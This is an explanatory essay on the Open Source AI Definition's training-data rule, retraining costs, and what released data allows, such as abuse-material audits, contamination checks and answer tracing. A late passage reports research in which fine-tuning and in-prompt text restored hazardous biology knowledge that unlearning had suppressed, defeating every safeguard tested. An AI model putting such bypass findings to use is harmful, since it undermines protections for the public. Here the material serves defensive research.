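# The argument that retraining costs make the release of AI training data pointless

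## The Open Source AI Definition and the argument from retraining cost

The Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) is a standard that sets out what a developer must release before calling an AI system open source. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that has maintained the Open Source Definition for software since 1998, published version 1.0 on 28 October 2024. Developers must publish a system's code and the numbers it learned in training, but they need not publish all the training data if they describe it in detail. People argued over this omission more than over any other part of the text. One reason its defenders gave was that hardly anyone can afford to retrain a large AI model from scratch, so releasing the complete training data would do little for openness.

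### How data becomes weights

A machine-learning model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine its output for a given input. The weights start out random. The training code feeds the model a batch of examples from the training data, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Training a large language model repeats this step an enormous number of times on specialised chips. The use of those chips, called "compute" in discussions of AI costs, is what makes training expensive.

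Retraining means doing all of this again from the start, on the original data or a changed version of it. Fine-tuning starts from finished weights and trains them further on a small amount of new data, at a small fraction of the cost. One participant in the forum discussion of the Open Source Initiative's *Draft v.0.0.9 of the Open Source AI Definition* (2024) pointed out that fine-tuning on new data does not produce the weights a developer would get by adding that data to the original set and training again. Fine-tuning also cannot remove bad records from the original data; it can only push the model away from what it learned from them.

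Many of the models people download are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the weights but withholds the training data and the full training code. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *On the current definition of open-source AI*, named Meta's Llama as the most popular of them in 2024. Far fewer models are fully open, with their training code and data released as well. Lambert's examples of models built for reproducibility were OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, Pythia from the research group EleutherAI, and the LLM360 project's models.

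### What the definition requires

The OSI took four freedoms from the older Free Software Definition and applied them to AI. Anyone may use the system for any purpose, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. Studying and modifying depend on having the work in a suitable form. Most software reaches its users as machine code, which people can barely read. Programmers instead work on source code, which a compiler turns into machine code. This difference gave rise to the idea of a "preferred form" for modification, meaning the form a developer would choose in order to change the work. For ordinary software that is the source code, and compiling it usually costs next to nothing. The closest equivalent to compiling in AI is training, which can be very expensive, so the debate over the definition came to include the cost of training.

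For machine learning, the preferred form in the OSAID has three parts. *Code* is the complete source code used to train and run the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data. *Parameters* are the weights. *Data Information* is a description of the training data detailed enough "so that a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". The description must cover where the data came from, how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, and where to find any data that is public or available from third parties.

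How much of the data itself a developer must share is less clear than it should be. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the official companion to the definition, sorts training data into four classes according to what the law allows.

| Class | What it is | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Data that anyone may copy, change and pass on | Share it |
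| Public | Data that anyone can inspect while it stays available | Disclose it, with full details of where to get it |
| Obtainable | Data that others can acquire, sometimes for a fee | Disclose it, with full details of where to get it |
| Unshareable | Data that the developer has an explainable reason not to share, such as personal information | Describe it closely enough that, for example, a hospital could build a dataset of the same structure from its own patients |

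The duty to share open data is in the FAQ, while the definition itself only requires developers to describe and list their data. Weeks before the final version, the Open Source Initiative admitted in *The Open Source AI Definition RC1 is available for comments* that it had failed to make clear the basic rule that "if you can share the data you must." With or without the duty in the FAQ, a developer can hold some data back and still qualify.

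According to the Open Source Initiative's account of the drafting, its volunteers tested whether a definition that did not require developers to release datasets would include Pythia but still exclude Llama, Grok and Phi. Pythia, OLMo, T5 and LLM360's Amber and CrystalCoder passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. So the dispute over full data was mostly about what to ask of developers who already publish a good deal.

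### Who argued from cost

In June 2024, while the definition was still a draft, a participant in the OSI's forum proposed that some organisation should recreate each system labelled open source, to show that the promise was real. Stefano Maffulli, then the OSI's executive director, did not expect anyone to do this. In the thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, he wrote that nobody was rebuilding OLMo or Pythia from scratch just to replicate the build before shipping it, as the Linux distribution Debian does with its software packages. He added that retraining would not produce an identical system and would certainly take time and money "without even generating academic points".

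Maffulli's argument was as much about motive as cost, since even a laboratory with chips to spare would have little reason to repeat someone else's training run. In the same post, Maffulli acknowledged that people do retrain to build better systems, and that retraining to fix a bug or a security flaw could make sense where working around the flaw would cost more.

Julia Ferraioli, who had opened the thread to argue for compulsory data, replied that wider adoption depends on being able to rebuild a model, whether or not anyone was doing so yet. A retrained model need not match the original exactly, so long as it gives statistically the same results. Mark Dingemanse, a language scientist on the same side, granted in the thread that very few parties have the compute to train such models, but he expected that to change and cited RedPajama as an attempt to replicate Llama. Maffulli thought the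 example proved the opposite, since RedPajama was an attempt at a new model with similar functions and a permissive licence. That seems a fair description of RedPajama, but it does little to support the case against releasing data. A team may also want the data to build a new model, and Dingemanse's complaint was that Meta's silence about its dataset had severely hampered the project.

Stephen O'Grady, an analyst at the research firm RedMonk, gave the most quotable version of the argument in *The Narrows Bridge*, published on 22 October 2024. O'Grady wrote that even with all the training data available, the number of entities able to use it to build their own replacements "could be counted on one hand". He said only that this "might be" the reality, and he was writing about large foundation models, the big general-purpose systems that other products build on. The essay opposes extending the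 term "open source" to AI at all, partly because the OSI's position on data would take so much explaining, so O'Grady was not using the point to defend the OSAID. He concedes that the pragmatists may be right on the facts but predicts that they will lose the public argument anyway.

A week later, and a day after the OSI released version 1.0, its board took questions at the All Things Open conference in Raleigh. An official from the US cybersecurity agency CISA asked how the definition could help with decisions about security risk. Thierry Carrez, the OSI's vice chair, answered that AI is hard to compare with ordinary software, partly because of the cost of producing a model. *OSI board AMA at All Things Open*, Brockmeier's (2024) report for the Linux news site LWN, paraphrases him as saying that rebuilding a model is not a practical goal for open source AI if only "a handful of companies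 and a handful of governments" have the means to do it. Carrez added that cheaper ways of fine-tuning and patching models were developing.

In LWN's *Comments on "OSI readies controversial Open AI definition"* (2024), one reader called having all the training data a nice idea but "useless in practice", arguing that nobody can meaningfully review so much data and that training again on the same data yields nothing new. Another saw "no real benefit" in requiring open datasets, citing worries about lawsuits and arguing that anyone who wanted a much better model would change its architecture and probably its dataset too. Neither argued mainly from the cost of retraining.

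### The argument in steps

Nobody in these exchanges set the argument out in full. Put together from what they said, it runs:

1. Few people or organisations can afford to retrain a large model.
2. Retraining is what full training data is for.
3. A component that few can use adds little to openness.

*Conclusion:* requiring full data release adds little to openness.

Maffulli's, O'Grady's and Carrez's remarks about retraining costs support, at most, a claim like "full data release adds little". None of them went as far as calling it "pointless". Maffulli named good reasons to retrain, O'Grady hedged with "might", and Carrez spoke of a practical goal and began with "if".

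Each premise can fail separately, and the first objections were not all to the same one. On premise 1, a reader replied under Brockmeier's report that people can rebuild some small models on commodity hardware, and that those are the ones that matter for understanding how models work. The range of model sizes is a problem for the argument regardless of the cost figures. O'Grady made the point only about large foundation models, so it is a poor reason for a rule in the OSAID, which covers machine-learning systems of every size.

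Premise 2 has to be read strictly, because the conclusion fails if full data has a substantial use other than retraining, such as auditing for bias, even if only three organisations can afford the compute. A long-time Debian contributor who posts as hartmans came close to saying this in the forum thread *Explaining the concept of data information*. hartmans wrote that retraining even Mistral 7B, a fairly small language model, was "entirely outside of my budget", and that the weights were the best form to have for using, modifying or sharing a model. Training data started to matter for understanding a model, although hartmans expected a good description to help more than the raw data would. On this view, much of the disagreement depends on which of the four freedoms a person ranks highest.

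Premise 3 is about the meaning of openness, which the cost of retraining cannot settle. Another commenter on LWN distrusted cost arguments in general, because they seem to imply that no software is open source unless its author also gives a working computer to anyone who wants to build it. The commenter also had a more practical worry, that someone who worked out how to do a $100 million training run on a $500 laptop would need the original data to show that the method works as well as the original.

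### Law, size and the preferred form

People who opposed a full-data rule had other arguments too, and often ran them together with cost.

The strongest argument against requiring developers to release all training data is legal. The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* (2024) uses the Pile, the dataset behind Pythia, as its main example. The Pile's hosts took it down after an allegation of copyright infringement, but sharing it appears to be legal in Japan, so under a full-data rule Pythia might be open source only there. The OSI also mentioned federated learning, a privacy-preserving training method that never creates a dataset to publish. Felix Reda, whom the *Open Source AI Definition* weekly update of 17 June 2024 identified as the forum user Senficon, added that EU exceptions for text and data mining let developers copy protected works for training but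 not republish them. A full-data rule would therefore leave only makers of proprietary models able to use those exceptions. A contributor to the forum thread *Training data access* argued that if openly licensed data were required, few open source models would remain beyond toys and research models of limited use.

This reasoning would hold even if retraining were free. It excuses developers only from sharing data that the law forbids them to share, whereas the cost argument, if sound, would also cover data they could lawfully release.

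The argument from the size of the data is much weaker. One commenter on LWN thought a data requirement would be extremely hard to impose for logistical reasons alone, given the volumes involved. But in the forum discussion of *The Open Source AI Definition v.1.0-RC1 is available for comments*, a participant noted that Amazon's cloud service already offers the petabytes of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, free of charge. Someone has to pay for the hosting, but data on this scale is already being hosted.

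Another argument is that practitioners modify a model's weights. The OSI held in its August 2024 draft that training data helps people study a system but is not part of the preferred form for changing one, since the model has already learned the "insights and correlations" in it. Some critics thought even the final definition asked for too much. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025) record their view that thousands of Llama derivatives show people can build on a model without its training code. This argument is harder to separate from cost. Developers fine-tune partly because it suits the job and partly because they cannot afford anything else. If training were as cheap as compiling, more of them might prefer to edit the data and retrain from scratch, at least for changes that fine-tuning handles badly.

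The OSI's official FAQ relies on the law and on the preferred form, not on the price of retraining. If anything, the FAQ counts against the retraining-cost argument, since the OSI requires open data to be shared however few people can train on it, and describes users who collect the available data and retrain a model without the unshareable part. Data Information is also meant to let a skilled person build a substantially equivalent system, which takes roughly as much compute as retraining. So if having few potential users were reason enough to drop full data from the requirements, it would also be a reason to drop much of Data Information, which neither Maffulli nor Carrez proposed.

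## How much retraining costs and who can pay for it

Training a language model from scratch can cost anywhere from a couple of hundred dollars to well over a hundred million, depending on the size of the model and how much text it learns from. Whether few people can afford to retrain a large model depends a good deal on what size counts as large.

### From operations to dollars

Developers count the work of training in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications, and they count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) gives the usual rule of thumb, crediting a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues:

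operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per weight to compute the model's output and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

Dividing the number of operations in a training run by the speed of a chip gives the chip-hours, and multiplying those by the hourly rent gives the price. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) prices the training of its own models at $2 an hour for each H100, the Nvidia processor (GPU) used. Its timings for a 32-billion-parameter model work out at about 3×10^14 useful operations per second per GPU, counting the time lost to crashes and restarts. The figures in *Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss 70-billion-parameter model, imply nearly the same speed on a similar chip.

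| Training run | Operations | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 1.2×10^20 | 110 | $220 |
| 7 billion parameters, 4 trillion tokens | 1.7×10^23 | 156,000 | $310,000 |
| A run of 10^26 operations | 10^26 | 93 million | $185 million |

A team that kept its chips busier, at 4×10^14 operations per second, would pay about $170, $230,000 and $140 million. The training times in *Introducing Olmicro*, a November 2026 announcement from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), imply that Nvidia's newer B300 runs at roughly 10^15 operations per second. At that speed, a B300 is cheaper if it rents for less than about $6 an hour.

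These prices cover one successful run. They leave out failed runs, trial experiments, staff, and collecting and cleaning the data, which together can easily cost more than the run itself. According to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), the final run of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, used only 37% of its project's energy. In *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix training data, one run of a 1-billion-parameter model on 32 billion tokens took 233 GPU-hours, while the whole project took about 51,000. Staff costs are harder to estimate, but the Olmo 3 paper has more than sixty authors.

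The original developers spent those extra GPU-hours finding out which settings and data worked. A full release includes those findings, so someone retraining a fully open model can skip much of that work. Without the data, a newcomer working from a description has to collect and filter it again, and the formula leaves out the cost of that labour.

### What developers have spent

Ettinger and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, which cost $2.75 million at the price they used. The main pretraining phase cost a little under $2 million. The rest went to later training stages, evaluations and time when part of the cluster was idle. They did not count research ideas that might have lengthened the schedule.

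Apertus was a bigger project. Its main run on 15 trillion tokens took 6.74×10^24 operations, slightly more than the rule of thumb gives, and about 6 million GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $12 million, although the team used a public supercomputer. For the next version, the developers trained the existing weights further instead of starting again. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the logged runs for a 70-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter model took roughly 2 million GPU-hours in total, and that the whole project was allocated 9 million.

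At the cheap end, *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model with 2 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens for about $6,900. The group used RTX 5090s, which are consumer graphics cards, and priced them at about 31 cents an hour. The group, from Tsinghua University, calls itself a "poor lab" in the title, but an investment firm helped it expand from 24 cards to 96 for the second phase of training, so even a cheap run can need more hardware than a laboratory has.

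Makers of the most capable models rarely publish how much computation they used for training. But on 4 December, Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that some of these models set new performance records. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quoted Anthropic as saying that many used "considerably less", and added that the count includes training after pretraining. Vladimir Nesov replied that the largest Claude models could still have used more than 10^26 operations, because the statement covers only "most" models.

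At the table's prices, most of these models cost less than $185 million each in compute. That is less than many outsiders had assumed, but still far more than a university could pay. O'Grady's "counted on one hand" may be too low even for these models, but he was right that few could pay for the most expensive runs.

The argument is much less convincing for the models that a full-data rule would affect most. Anthropic releases neither Claude's weights nor its training data, so nobody is deciding whether to call Claude open source. Developers who might want the label have been training models like Olmo 3 and Apertus, which cost a few million dollars to train, or perhaps ten or twenty million. An individual cannot pay that, but a national research programme, a mid-sized company or a university with a large grant can.

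### Repeating a run and matching its performance

These costs are falling, and they are falling faster for someone who only wants to match a model's performance than for someone who wants to repeat a particular training run. Repeating a run requires processing the same tokens through the same number of weights, so the savings come mainly from cheaper hardware. Someone who only wants to match the performance can also use better methods, which need fewer operations.

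Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure the gain from better methods. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, *C*, and modelled it as

*C* = *k* × log(operations) + *b*

Here *k* is how much a model gains from extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the training recipe. They estimated *k* at 0.168 from three generations of Meta's Llama models, and found that *b* rose by about 0.297 a year among the leading models. The number of operations needed to reach a fixed score therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

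A sixfold reduction each year compounds to a factor of 216 over three years. Matching a model that took $185 million of compute would then cost about $860,000. For comparison, if the price of a computing operation fell by 30% a year, repeating the original run would still cost $63 million after three years.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, and three years at the fiftyfold rate would bring the $185 million model down to about $1,500, which is hard to believe. They also assumed that methods improve at the same rate for small and large runs. Davidson (2026) explains why that may be wrong in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* Many new methods help only in large runs and make little difference, or even hurt, in small ones. The three-year calculation goes from a very large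 run to one about two hundred times smaller, so it may well overstate how far the cost would fall.

A version of the small model Puro-2B that cost about $4,400 scored higher on average than Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B across fifteen benchmarks. Nobody outside Alibaba could have repeated Qwen2's training run, because the company did not release the data. Repeating a run remains expensive even when the developer publishes the recipe. Luo and colleagues estimate a cost of $719,000 for SmolLM3-3B, which was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens. Ai2's largest Olmicro model roughly matched it in late 2026 with less than half as many tokens.

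This partly supports the cost argument, because a person who can get equal performance for a fraction of the price has less reason to repeat an old run. But Ho and colleagues count better data as part of a better recipe. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, showing the model the higher-rated documents later in training improved performance as much as using about 1.65 times the compute. A developer who wants to try that on someone else's model needs the documents it was trained on.

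### Models that one person can retrain

Many of the systems the OSAID covers are much smaller than a chatbot, and one researcher can retrain some of them without a grant. One example is ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights that has been a standard in research for years. Another is the Opus audio codec, which compresses speech for internet calls and uses small neural networks to fill in the gaps when data goes missing.

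With models this small, getting the data can be harder than paying for the compute. ImageNet, the usual training set for ResNet-50, is available for academic use to people who apply or accept its terms, and redistributing it is a legal problem because many people own the photographs. This is part of the legal argument against releasing data, and the price of retraining a small model does not strengthen that argument.

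A defender of the cost argument could answer that the definition needs one rule for all models, and that large language models matter most. But the defender would then need a reason other than cost for the rule, because a requirement to publish training data would still help many people who work with small models, even if few could use the data for large ones.

### Do people rerun open models?

The ability to pay matters less if nobody wants to retrain, as Maffulli suggested when he wrote that nobody was rebuilding OLMo or Pythia just to replicate them. By the rule of thumb, retraining the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, would cost about $40,000, so price alone does not explain why people would choose not to do it.

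Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained the smaller Pythia models in *PolyPythias*, doing 45 new runs, nine for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They wanted to know how much of a model's behaviour is luck, so they kept the data, code and settings the same and changed only the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the way the code shuffles and packs the documents. They also list earlier projects of this type, including 25 runs of Google's BERT and ten of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 design.

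So Maffulli was wrong, at least as a general rule, that retraining would bring no "academic points". The work by van der Wal and colleagues doesn't refute his narrower claim, because they were not checking a build before shipping it to users. They were also not complete outsiders, since their senior author, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, was the lead author of the original Pythia paper.

Retraining can also be too expensive for many academics, even when it is cheap by industry standards. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters for lack of compute, and offered their results to researchers who could not train even a model of that size. All 45 runs together would cost only about $20,000 at the table's prices, though probably more in practice because small models tend to use chips less efficiently.

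Dingemanse and Maffulli disagreed about RedPajama, but both treated it as stronger evidence than it is. The RedPajama team did not have Llama's training data, so it could not have repeated Meta's training run. Its choice to build something similar is therefore weak evidence of what people would do with the original data.

### Why a rerun gives different weights

Maffulli's other objection was that retraining does not produce an identical system, because the starting weights and the order of the training data are random. As an LWN commenter pointed out, fixing the seed removes this randomness, so the same code and data in the same environment should give the same weights.

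The hardware and software used in training are hard to keep the same. Computers round numbers, so adding three of them in a different order can give a slightly different total, and different chips and software versions add in different orders. These differences can grow over many thousands of training steps. Another LWN commenter thought attempts to recreate the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 exactly were unlikely to succeed, even though its dataset and training process are known, because of changes in hardware, fixes to software libraries and even particular corrupted images.

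Ferraioli answered that statistically equivalent results are enough. The 45 new Pythia runs and the five originals are a fairly demanding test of that, since van der Wal and colleagues deliberately changed the seed. Average accuracy for each model size stayed much the same, except in two runs of the largest model, where the error jumped during training. Models that differed only in their seed agreed less on individual questions, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

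Ferraioli was right if the test is average performance, but less clearly right for someone who needs to know how a model will answer a particular question. The two odd runs also mean that a single failed replication proves little, so a careful replicator may need to pay for several runs.

### Testing an improvement

In the OSI forum, Mo Zhou, who had worked on a machine-learning policy for Debian, gave a more ordinary reason to retrain. He was replying in *The Missing Third Leg* to Sam, who had transcribed the OSI's town hall meetings with Whisper large-v2, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. OpenAI released Whisper's code and weights under an open source licence but withheld the training data.

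Zhou described how researchers usually improve on somebody else's model. They reproduce it, check that it performs as reported, then make a change and see whether the new version does better. If they have to train on different data, scoring both versions on the same test set still shows which one is better, but not whether the change or the data made the difference.

Without the original data, a researcher could still test a modification to Whisper fairly by training the original design and the modified one on the same substitute dataset. This would take two full training runs and would not show whether the change improves Whisper as OpenAI trained it. With the original data, the researcher could compare the released model with the modified one and train only the latter, provided that the improvement is larger than the usual difference between training runs with different random seeds. For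 a model like the 7-billion-parameter one in the table, avoiding the second run would save about $310,000.

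## What training data is good for without retraining the model

Zhou's comparison still ends in a training run, which fits the cost argument's second premise, that full training data is for retraining. But people also search released data, count what is in it and match it against a model's output, all without training anything. When they do train a model, it is often far smaller than the one whose data they are studying. Taken strictly, the premise is false. How much that matters depends on what people learn from these uses, and on whether a good description of the data, such as the OSAID's Data Information, would have worked as well.

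### Searching for illegal and personal material

LAION-5B is a list of links to more than five billion images on the web, with a caption for each. The developers of the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney trained on parts of it. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory checked it for child sexual abuse material. According to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers mainly compared hashes, or digital fingerprints, of the images with databases of known abuse images, and did not view the pictures. They found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*.

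LAION, the non-profit that compiled the list, took it offline. To clean it, LAION (2024) compared the hashes it had already computed for its images with 16.2 million hashes from two child-protection organisations. It removed 2,236 links, about half of them probably dead, all of which its own filters had missed. Anyone with an old copy can delete the entries that are not in the new list. There are millions of these, mostly harmless, so comparing the two lists does not reveal which entries are illegal. 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images* reported that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection later found more than 120 images of known victims in NudeNet, another public dataset, which more than 250 academic works had used or cited.

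A random sample of a million entries from LAION-5B would have had an 84% chance of containing none of the 1,008 validated links, which made up about one in 5.8 million entries. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) similarly argues for indexing whole text datasets because samples can miss rare clusters of harmful content.

The Stanford check was possible without a full data release, because LAION-5B was only a list of links and captions. The OSAID already requires developers to say where to get public data. A developer could meet that rule by listing every item, which would make the same check possible, at least while the images stayed online.

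The datasheet for DataComp CommonPool, a similar list of 12.8 billion images, correctly warned that the dataset was "highly likely" to contain sensitive data, but nobody could have worked out the scale of the problem from that warning. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong, Hutson and colleagues estimated that the dataset includes at least 136,000 images of people's résumés, and that the face-blurring tool had missed at least 100 million images of real faces.

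When a company keeps its data private, outsiders depend on what it chooses to report. In 2025 Amazon told the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) that it had removed about a million suspected abuse images and videos from its training data. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) quoted an NCMEC official who called the reports "inactionable" because they included almost nothing about where the material came from. Amazon later reviewed all 1,098,047 items and concluded that 99.6% were false alarms, leaving 4,376. The original count was about 250 times too high, and nobody outside the company could have corrected it. Still, Amazon could hardly have published the images, and NCMEC needed their web addresses instead.

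Releasing training data also helps people who want to misuse it. Anyone could have used the original LAION-5B list to look for abuse images. Hong and colleagues point out that CommonPool's face-blurring records make it easy to extract the faces.

### Looking for test questions

If a model's training data included the questions in a test, its score may reflect memory more than ability. Developers call this contamination, and checking for it mostly means searching the training data for the test's questions.

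Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, ran search and counting tools on ten datasets totaling more than 35 terabytes, using one large server and a search index. They found contamination from several well-known language tests, including the Winograd Schema Challenge. About half the documents in RedPajama were duplicates. The longest document in both RedPajama and the Pile was a commercial encyclopedia of 28 million tokens, so the tools can also find copyrighted work. They observed that developers usually describe how they built a large text dataset but don't document what it contains. Data Information mainly describes how the developer built the dataset, so it could easily omit the contents too.

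*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports a newer check for any run of 13 words that a test item shared with the training text. It covered 303,139 items from 12 tests, and samples of up to a million documents from each of four datasets. For nine of the tests, under 0.3% of the items matched in every sample. When the researchers dropped the matching questions and rescored their models, the advantage they had reported did not change. That is reassuring, but a large dataset can have billions of documents, so a full search would probably find more matches. The method also misses reworded questions.

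Without the training data, outsiders have to take the developer's word for what it contains. *The German Commons* (2025), which introduces a large collection of openly licensed German text, says that users of many open-weight models "can only trust, but not verify" that the training data contained no test questions.

### Tracing an answer to its source

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that takes an answer from one of Ai2's OLMo models and shows which phrases appear word for word in the training data. For the largest of these models, that means searching 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. The team prepared an index that lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it, so a computer can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary, without scanning everything. The tool keeps the longest and rarest matches,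 fetches up to ten documents for each, and puts the most relevant first. In 98 test conversations, this took 4.5 seconds on average on a server with no GPUs but 40 terabytes of fast storage.

In one example, OLMo solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, and OLMoTrace found a line of the calculation in the model's later training data. Such a match helps people judge how impressive the answer is, but Liu and colleagues warn that it does not show that the document caused the answer. Exact matching also works less well on edited text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace performed much worse than another method on code with renamed variables when the snippets were longer than 15 tokens.

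Researchers can also use the data to measure how much a model has memorised. They give the model the opening of a document or the caption of a picture and check how closely its output matches the original, which only requires running the model. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work in which captions from the training data led Stable Diffusion to produce near copies of training images. Publishers can run this test on their own articles without any released data. One LWN commenter said the *New York Times* had shown in its lawsuit that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced its columns almost word for word. But a publisher cannot tell how much else a model has memorised, and a model's failure to reproduce an article does not prove that the article was never in the data.

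Researchers use statistical methods to try to infer from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a given text. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) tests one such method partly on Pythia, because its training data, the Pile, has separate training and held-out sets, so researchers know which texts were used in training. For a collection of book excerpts, the researchers had to leave out books from 2022 because they could not be sure whether those had been used in training. Even methods designed to work without access to the training data therefore need some fully open models to check them against.

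Finding the examples that caused a behaviour is harder still. Influence functions, the classic method, estimate how much each training example contributed to an output from how that example would change the model's weights. Liu and colleagues considered them intractable for trillions of tokens. *TRAK* (2023) tests a different method on a much smaller problem. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on a set of abstracts, identified the facts it got right only after fine-tuning, and checked whether the method could find the abstracts that stated them. The surest way to confirm such an estimate is to retrain without those examples, which for a large model means paying for another full training run.

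### Experiments on smaller models

Researchers can often learn how a dataset would affect a large model by training a much smaller one. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination. Results from the 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which of two datasets would work better for the billion-parameter model about 80% of the time.

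At $2 a GPU-hour and the chip speeds in the previous section, one of these 150-million-parameter models would cost about $25 to train and a billion-parameter model about $1,100, or somewhat more in practice. Comparing two datasets with the small models would cost about $50 instead of $2,200. Each small model needs only 15 billion tokens, so a random sample of a large dataset would be enough. Magnusson and colleagues tested models only up to one billion parameters, so their results don't establish whether the same datasets would also produce the better models at 70 billion.

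Some questions need more computation. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) examined whether removing text related to biological weapons from the training data would keep a model from learning dangerous facts. The team used a list of 6,178 technical terms to flag every document that contained at least two, which came to 8.4% of the main dataset. Some versions of the filter removed all of these documents, while others used a small classifier to decide which ones to remove. On labelled test documents, the word list caught about 98% of the relevant ones, but roughly half of what it flagged was harmless. The team could get these filter results without training a large language model. Filtering took under 1% of the computation of a training run, although it occupied 80 H100s for about a day and a half.

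To see how filtering the training data affected a model, O'Brien and colleagues had to train several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One run took about 15,600 GPU-hours, or $31,000 at $2 an hour, and the compute contract for all the runs came to $476,000. With the strictest filter, accuracy on one set of biology questions fell from 36% to 24%, about what guessing would give. Accuracy on a multiple-choice set fell from 43% to 35%, still well above the 25% expected from guessing. The average on four general tests barely changed.

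The cost argument is stronger here, since few people have half a million dollars for a project like this. But O'Brien and colleagues trained mainly on DCLM, an open collection of web pages, and did not need the training data from anyone else's model. Work of this kind depends more on good public datasets than on what any one developer releases.

### Fine-tuning and unlearning as substitutes

The LWN reader who said that nobody can meaningfully review all the data was right about reading it, but much less so about searching it. Searching works best for things people already know to look for, such as a listed image or a test question. Another LWN commenter argued that someone who does not know what is wrong with a model will probably have the same trouble with the full data, and that the model at least offers a digested version to query. That is a fair point about unknown problems, but querying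 the model cannot establish that a particular document was absent from the training data, whereas searching the data can come close.

Defenders also say that fine-tuning covers most of the changes people want. That seems right for adding a skill, a style or a new subject. Developers can often leave the weights unchanged and put relevant documents in the prompt instead, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. Removing something is much harder. A participant in *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* gave the example of someone who wants a version of a model without any Wikipedia content, but can't make one under a definition of open source AI that doesn't include the data.

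Another participant in the same thread wrote that studies had confirmed that a language model can unlearn specific material without access to the original data. O'Brien and colleagues' experiments are a good test of this claim because they compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model further to scramble its internal processing of unwanted material. Circuit breaking needs examples of that material, but not the original training data. It worked about as well as filtering under ordinary questioning, and slightly better on multiple-choice questions.

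When the team fine-tuned the models on some unrelated Wikipedia text, the circuit-breaking models soon began answering the biology questions again, while the filtered models did no better than before. The filtered models largely withstood even 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology papers chosen to restore what they lacked, more than ten times what existing methods applied after training could resist. The forum participant was right that unlearning can be done without the original data, but much of the material seems to stay in the weights after such unlearning, and anyone who downloads them can recover it.

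This is one study of one subject at one model size, and better unlearning methods may be developed. Filtering also fell short, because the filtered models could still answer when the team put the relevant text in the prompt, and combining that with fine-tuning defeated every defence. In another group's tests on smaller models, filtering out toxic and harmful text gave little protection against attempts to get harmful answers, whereas circuit breaking helped. Unlearning may be enough for a company that runs a model on its own servers, where nobody else can fine-tune it. It works less well for open models, because their users can change the weights.

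### When a description is enough

A description can replace the data for many of these uses if it is exact enough for others to rebuild the dataset. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training run on 400 billion tokens from four public sources, with only three simple filters. Anyone with the random seed and the same versions of the sources can reproduce all the training data in order. Few datasets are that simple, and sources can disappear, as the Pile did from its original host. The table therefore separates descriptions that allow a rebuild from those that do not.

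| Use | Weights only | Data Information | Full data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding illegal, personal or copyrighted material | Only what the model reproduces when prompted | Enough if it lists every item and the links still work; a general description is not | Enough, for things people know to look for |
| Checking for test questions | Statistical hints at best | Enough only if others can rebuild the dataset | Enough for exact or close copies |
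| Tracing an answer to its source | Not enough | Enough only if others can rebuild the dataset | Enough for word-for-word matches, which do not prove cause |
| Measuring memorisation | Enough for texts the tester already has | Helps testers choose texts; an overall rate needs a rebuild | Enough, including for an overall rate |
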